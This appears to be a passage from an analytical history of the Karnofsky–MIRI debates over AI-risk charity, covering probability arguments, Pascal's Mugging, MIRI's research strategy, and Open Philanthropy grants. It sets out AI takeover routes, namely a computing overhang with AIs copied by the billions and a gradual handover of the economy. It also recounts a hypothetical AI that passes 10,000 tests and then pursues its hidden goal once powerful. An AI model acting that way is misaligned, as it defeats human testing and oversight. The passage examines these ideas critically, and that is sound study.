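He added that machines could take over quickly even without improving themselves. Computers might become powerful enough for general AI long before anyone wrote the software, a situation he called a "computing overhang". Once somebody wrote it, the number of such AIs could grow from one to ten billion as fast as people could copy files.

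Having several routes to catastrophe does raise the total risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% from runaway self-improvement, 10% from a computing overhang, and 20% from people slowly handing the economy to machines they can't control. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 39%.

That calculation is valid only if the routes don't share a doubtful step. All three need machines whose goals conflict with people's. If the figures above are conditional on that conflict, and the probability of the conflict is 50%, the total falls to about 19%. Muehlhauser's second step is a shared requirement of this kind, so his argument is still partly a chain.

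Identifying more routes to disaster also doesn't make a particular remedy more useful. A proof that an AI's goals will survive when it rewrites itself would do little about a slow handover of the economy. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute was not relying on one theory. It wanted a team of experts who could tell from an AI's mathematics how it would affect the things people value. They would also judge which research was likely to become obsolete.

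This is a good answer to the third objection, since such experts would be useful in almost any scenario. But it changes what a donor is paying for. Karnofsky replied in the comments that the Institute might be trying to build a Friendly AI, to develop a theory for other builders, or to reduce the risk from AI in any way it could. He wanted much stronger evidence that the team was exceptional if its task was the last of these, because a donor would have to trust the team and couldn't check whether it had produced what it promised, as she could with a narrower task.

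### Doubts about the organisation

He didn't think the Institute had provided that evidence. In his view, an organisation making such important claims should have been able to win impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but their talks at the Singularity Summit led him to think both disagreed with the Institute. In the 2011 exchange published by GiveWell, Tallinn had also named Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on general AI and had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky.

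Karnofsky also complained that the Institute hoped to build general AI before anyone else but had never tested itself on something smaller, such as a commercial product. Its staff and supporters seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational, and they cited the Sequences as evidence. He had enjoyed the Sequences, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that their author could play. He also pointed to a 2009 theft of $118,803, or 22% of that year's budget.

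Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He reported that two former employees had taken the money, that the Institute had won judgments ordering them to repay it, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He agreed that the staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and admitted that the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. But he argued that rationality is only a weak predictor of success, weaker than inheriting a billion dollars. Karnofsky answered that rationality should be a strong predictor among people as well off and educated as the Institute's supporters.

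In the Institute's favour, Muehlhauser cited the Sequences, the Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction by Yudkowsky that had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. The leading AI textbook also discussed Friendly AI. This is good evidence that the Institute could draw attention to AI, but attention doesn't always reduce the danger. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the 2010 Summit, and Thiel became an early investor in their company, DeepMind. DeepMind went on to build some of the most capable AIs of the next decade.

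Karnofsky recommended that donors who cared about human extinction put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could give to a charity later. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, asked him to describe an organisation impressive enough for the broadest mission, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors followed Karnofsky's advice. The challenge was fair, because waiting for a better charity makes sense only if one is likely to appear.

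After reading the Institute's replies, Karnofsky listed the main disagreements that remained:

- He did not accept that preventing extinction should outweigh every other charitable aim.
- He was not persuaded that AI was the most important threat to human survival. Muehlhauser had explained how valuable a solution would be, but not how likely a donor was to help bring one about.
- He compared the Institute with every charity that asks for money, while Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky compared it with the few that worked on AI.

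He thought the first and last of these came from a deep difference in worldview.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

That difference was related to a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for ten dollars and promises to use magic to save 10^16 lives. If there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves 10,000 lives on average, far more than ten dollars would save at any ordinary charity. Most people would keep their money, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the calculation.

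Karnofsky said supporters often defended the Institute with the same kind of reasoning. They told him the stakes made it a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its staff not especially capable. Muehlhauser had quoted an estimate by Bostrom that human extinction would prevent more than 10^16 future lives, so the calculation with the stranger applies almost unchanged.

Ignoring any probability below some threshold is a flawed solution, because whether people took a risk seriously could depend on how they described it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, and the threshold could fall between those two numbers. Karnofsky didn't use such a rule. He agreed that a vast possible benefit doesn't disqualify a charity, but he wanted strong arguments that the charity could help to bring it about.

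Muehlhauser replied that the Institute didn't rely on tiny probabilities, because it thought its chance of making a large difference was not tiny. In the *Less Wrong* thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader asked where that estimate came from. Yudkowsky answered that one more person makes little difference where many are already working, but almost nobody else was doing this work. His answer explains why the Institute might make progress. Another reader objected that progress isn't success, because getting 80% of the way to Friendly AI is no use if someone else finishes a dangerous AI first.

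A research fellow at MIRI also thought a "medium" chance was a big overestimate. He believed MIRI had reduced the risk of extinction by less than ten percentage points but could be well worth funding anyway. Governments had spent more than $100 million on tracking asteroids, although he put the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in 100 million.

His argument is better than either Yudkowsky's optimism or an appeal to tiny chances. The benefit would be so large that even the 0.5% in the invented example would justify a small research budget. But a donor would still need some reason to believe 0.5% rather than a thousandth of it, and the Institute's main texts provide little.

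### From the lemmas to a plan

The blog post on the five theses comes closest to explaining what the Institute should do. Its lemmas are that programmers can't simply list good-sounding goals and that Friendly AI takes much more work than a careless design. MIRI draws two "strategic implications" from them.

The first is that research on the foundations should begin as early as possible. Even assuming infinite computing power, nobody could describe how to work out what people would want on reflection or how to keep an AI's goals stable. Basic research also often takes a long time.

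The lemmas give a reason to do the work, but whether to start now depends on how much of it researchers must do in sequence. Suppose a theory takes twenty steps, each lasting a year and depending on the one before. If dangerous AI is thirty years away, somebody has to start within ten years, because hiring more people later wouldn't make the steps go faster. If researchers could do all twenty steps at once, they could wait until they knew what kind of AI they were dealing with.

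The research fellow who defended a small chance of success also argued that AIs could later help with the problem. If 10 to 50 people could solve it in under 50 years, he said, a few hundred AIs slightly more capable than people, each running 1,200 times as fast, should be able to solve it in less than a month. Another participant doubted that AIs would be as good at the philosophical parts of the problem as at the technical ones. If they weren't, they might speed up dangerous AI more than they helped with safety, and people would have very little time to check their work. That risk makes some early research sensible as insurance, but it doesn't show that the Institute had chosen the right problems.

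The other implication is that a careful project needs an advantage over careless competitors to finish first. MIRI thought bringing together the smartest researchers might matter more than giant supercomputers. It warned that if people left this to chance, careless projects would have an advantage too large for casual altruism to overcome.

The extra difficulty of Friendliness doesn't by itself show that a careful project is necessary. That conclusion also requires that the first project to succeed decides the outcome, which Hanson disputed, and that nobody can slow the other projects down or make them more careful. The post's main worry, that nobody knew how to build a safe self-improving AI, is also an argument for stopping everyone until somebody does. And even if a careful project is necessary, it doesn't follow that the Institute should run it.

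### Who would check the careful project?

In May 2012, Wei Dai also asked how anyone could ensure that a Friendly AI team would be sane enough. Karnofsky had already quoted Wei Dai's comparison between proofs about AI and proofs in cryptography. After decades of practice, cryptographers still find that a proof of security is wrong or proves the wrong thing. Wei Dai expected proofs about AI to be even more error-prone, and he expected that researchers would not have decades to improve them.

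A team that had spent ten years on a design would find it hard to admit that the design was unsafe, especially if it believed that a careless rival was only months behind. The post's call for a careful project to win the race makes this problem worse, because a team that believes it must come first has a strong reason to switch on an AI it doesn't fully trust. Muehlhauser had himself raised the possibility that nobody would be altruistic enough to choose a Friendly AI over one that would make them king of the universe.

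Outsiders could check such a team only if they could read its reasoning. In 2013 MIRI decided to put little effort into expository work. It expected its existing publications, a forthcoming survey of safety proposals and Bostrom's book to cover most of what was needed. A *Less Wrong* commenter thought it was crazy that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out so much and never written it down.

Muehlhauser largely agreed. He said he had tried many times to get the material written up, but paying the two men more would not make them write faster. Hiring someone to interview them had mostly failed, except when he wrote the notes himself. He also said that when he asked useful new people how they had found MIRI, the most common answer had become *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. More fiction might therefore have brought in more donors and researchers than another explanation of the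 argument, but it would not have helped anyone find mistakes in the argument.

### The conversation of October 2013

According to MIRI (2014), Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, then a biophysicist there. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, opens with Karnofsky admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often called MIRI's strategy bad without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. The post on the five theses was nearly six months old, but it had not made the plan clear even to these well-informed critics.

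Yudkowsky said that MIRI intended to deal with the problem because civilisation wasn't doing so. He had never had much hope of handing a set of results to a careless project thirty years later, because he thought its builders would need to have designed for safety from the start. Muehlhauser had moved MIRI from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013, partly because nobody else was doing the technical work. He also said that this work attracted more intelligent people and more academic interest, and that he expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to solve the technical problems. Most of these are reasons to expect a better research group, but they don't show that its results would make an AI safe.

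The longest dispute was about testing. Yudkowsky trusted statistics as long as conditions stayed the same. If someone draws from a barrel a thousand times without a failure, the next draw is probably safe. But he thought a superintelligence would be like a new barrel. He imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles, and which at first can do so only by making people happy. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes powerful enough to cover the world with artificial smiling faces and does that instead of making people happy.

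Steinhardt and Amodei objected, much as Loosemore had, that an AI with such a crude grasp of the world would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky's answer, close to Bensinger's, was that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers had misunderstood its goal. This doesn't settle whether programmers who tested the AI as it grew would fail to notice its actual goal.

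Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems needed solving, but he wanted to wait for a laboratory where researchers could experiment on an actual AI. Yudkowsky thought researchers first had to know what a solution would look like with unlimited computing power. Otherwise they would be like someone trying to build a theorem-proving machine without understanding how an ideal one would work.

Towards the end of this discussion, they found a question that evidence could help answer. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people could make an AI's internal workings easier to understand. Amodei thought this was the centre of the debate. Yudkowsky expected researchers to look first for methods that worked and try to understand them afterwards. His prediction has held up well, since companies sell language models to millions of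 people while understanding only parts of how they work.

Some of Yudkowsky's other expectations were less accurate. He thought neural networks had lost out to other methods, but Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt also argued that developers would have good reasons to build AIs that infer people's goals. When Steinhardt couldn't name anyone working on the general problem, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years. In 2017, Amodei and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Companies later adapted this method to train language models. It is far from the full solution Yudkowsky wanted, but developers had started on the problem much sooner than he expected.

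Karnofsky and MIRI met again in January 2014, and MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) links to a 41-page transcript.

### Grants, reservations and a change of plan

Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger but was not convinced that MIRI's research was the answer. By 2016, when he published his new view, he was leading Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It thought MIRI had made limited progress on its main research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund.

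Open Philanthropy gave more once it had better evidence of the quality of MIRI's work. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after a respected outside researcher strongly praised its work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2020 it awarded about $7.7 million over two years. The outside review was the kind of test Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. It showed that MIRI could do good mathematics, but not that the mathematics would make an AI safe.

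At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that a major research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. One reader wondered whether extra effort would be better directed at enhancing human minds, for example by uploading them to computers. Another asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy. Twelve years earlier, Karnofsky had asked a similar question about MIRI's track record.
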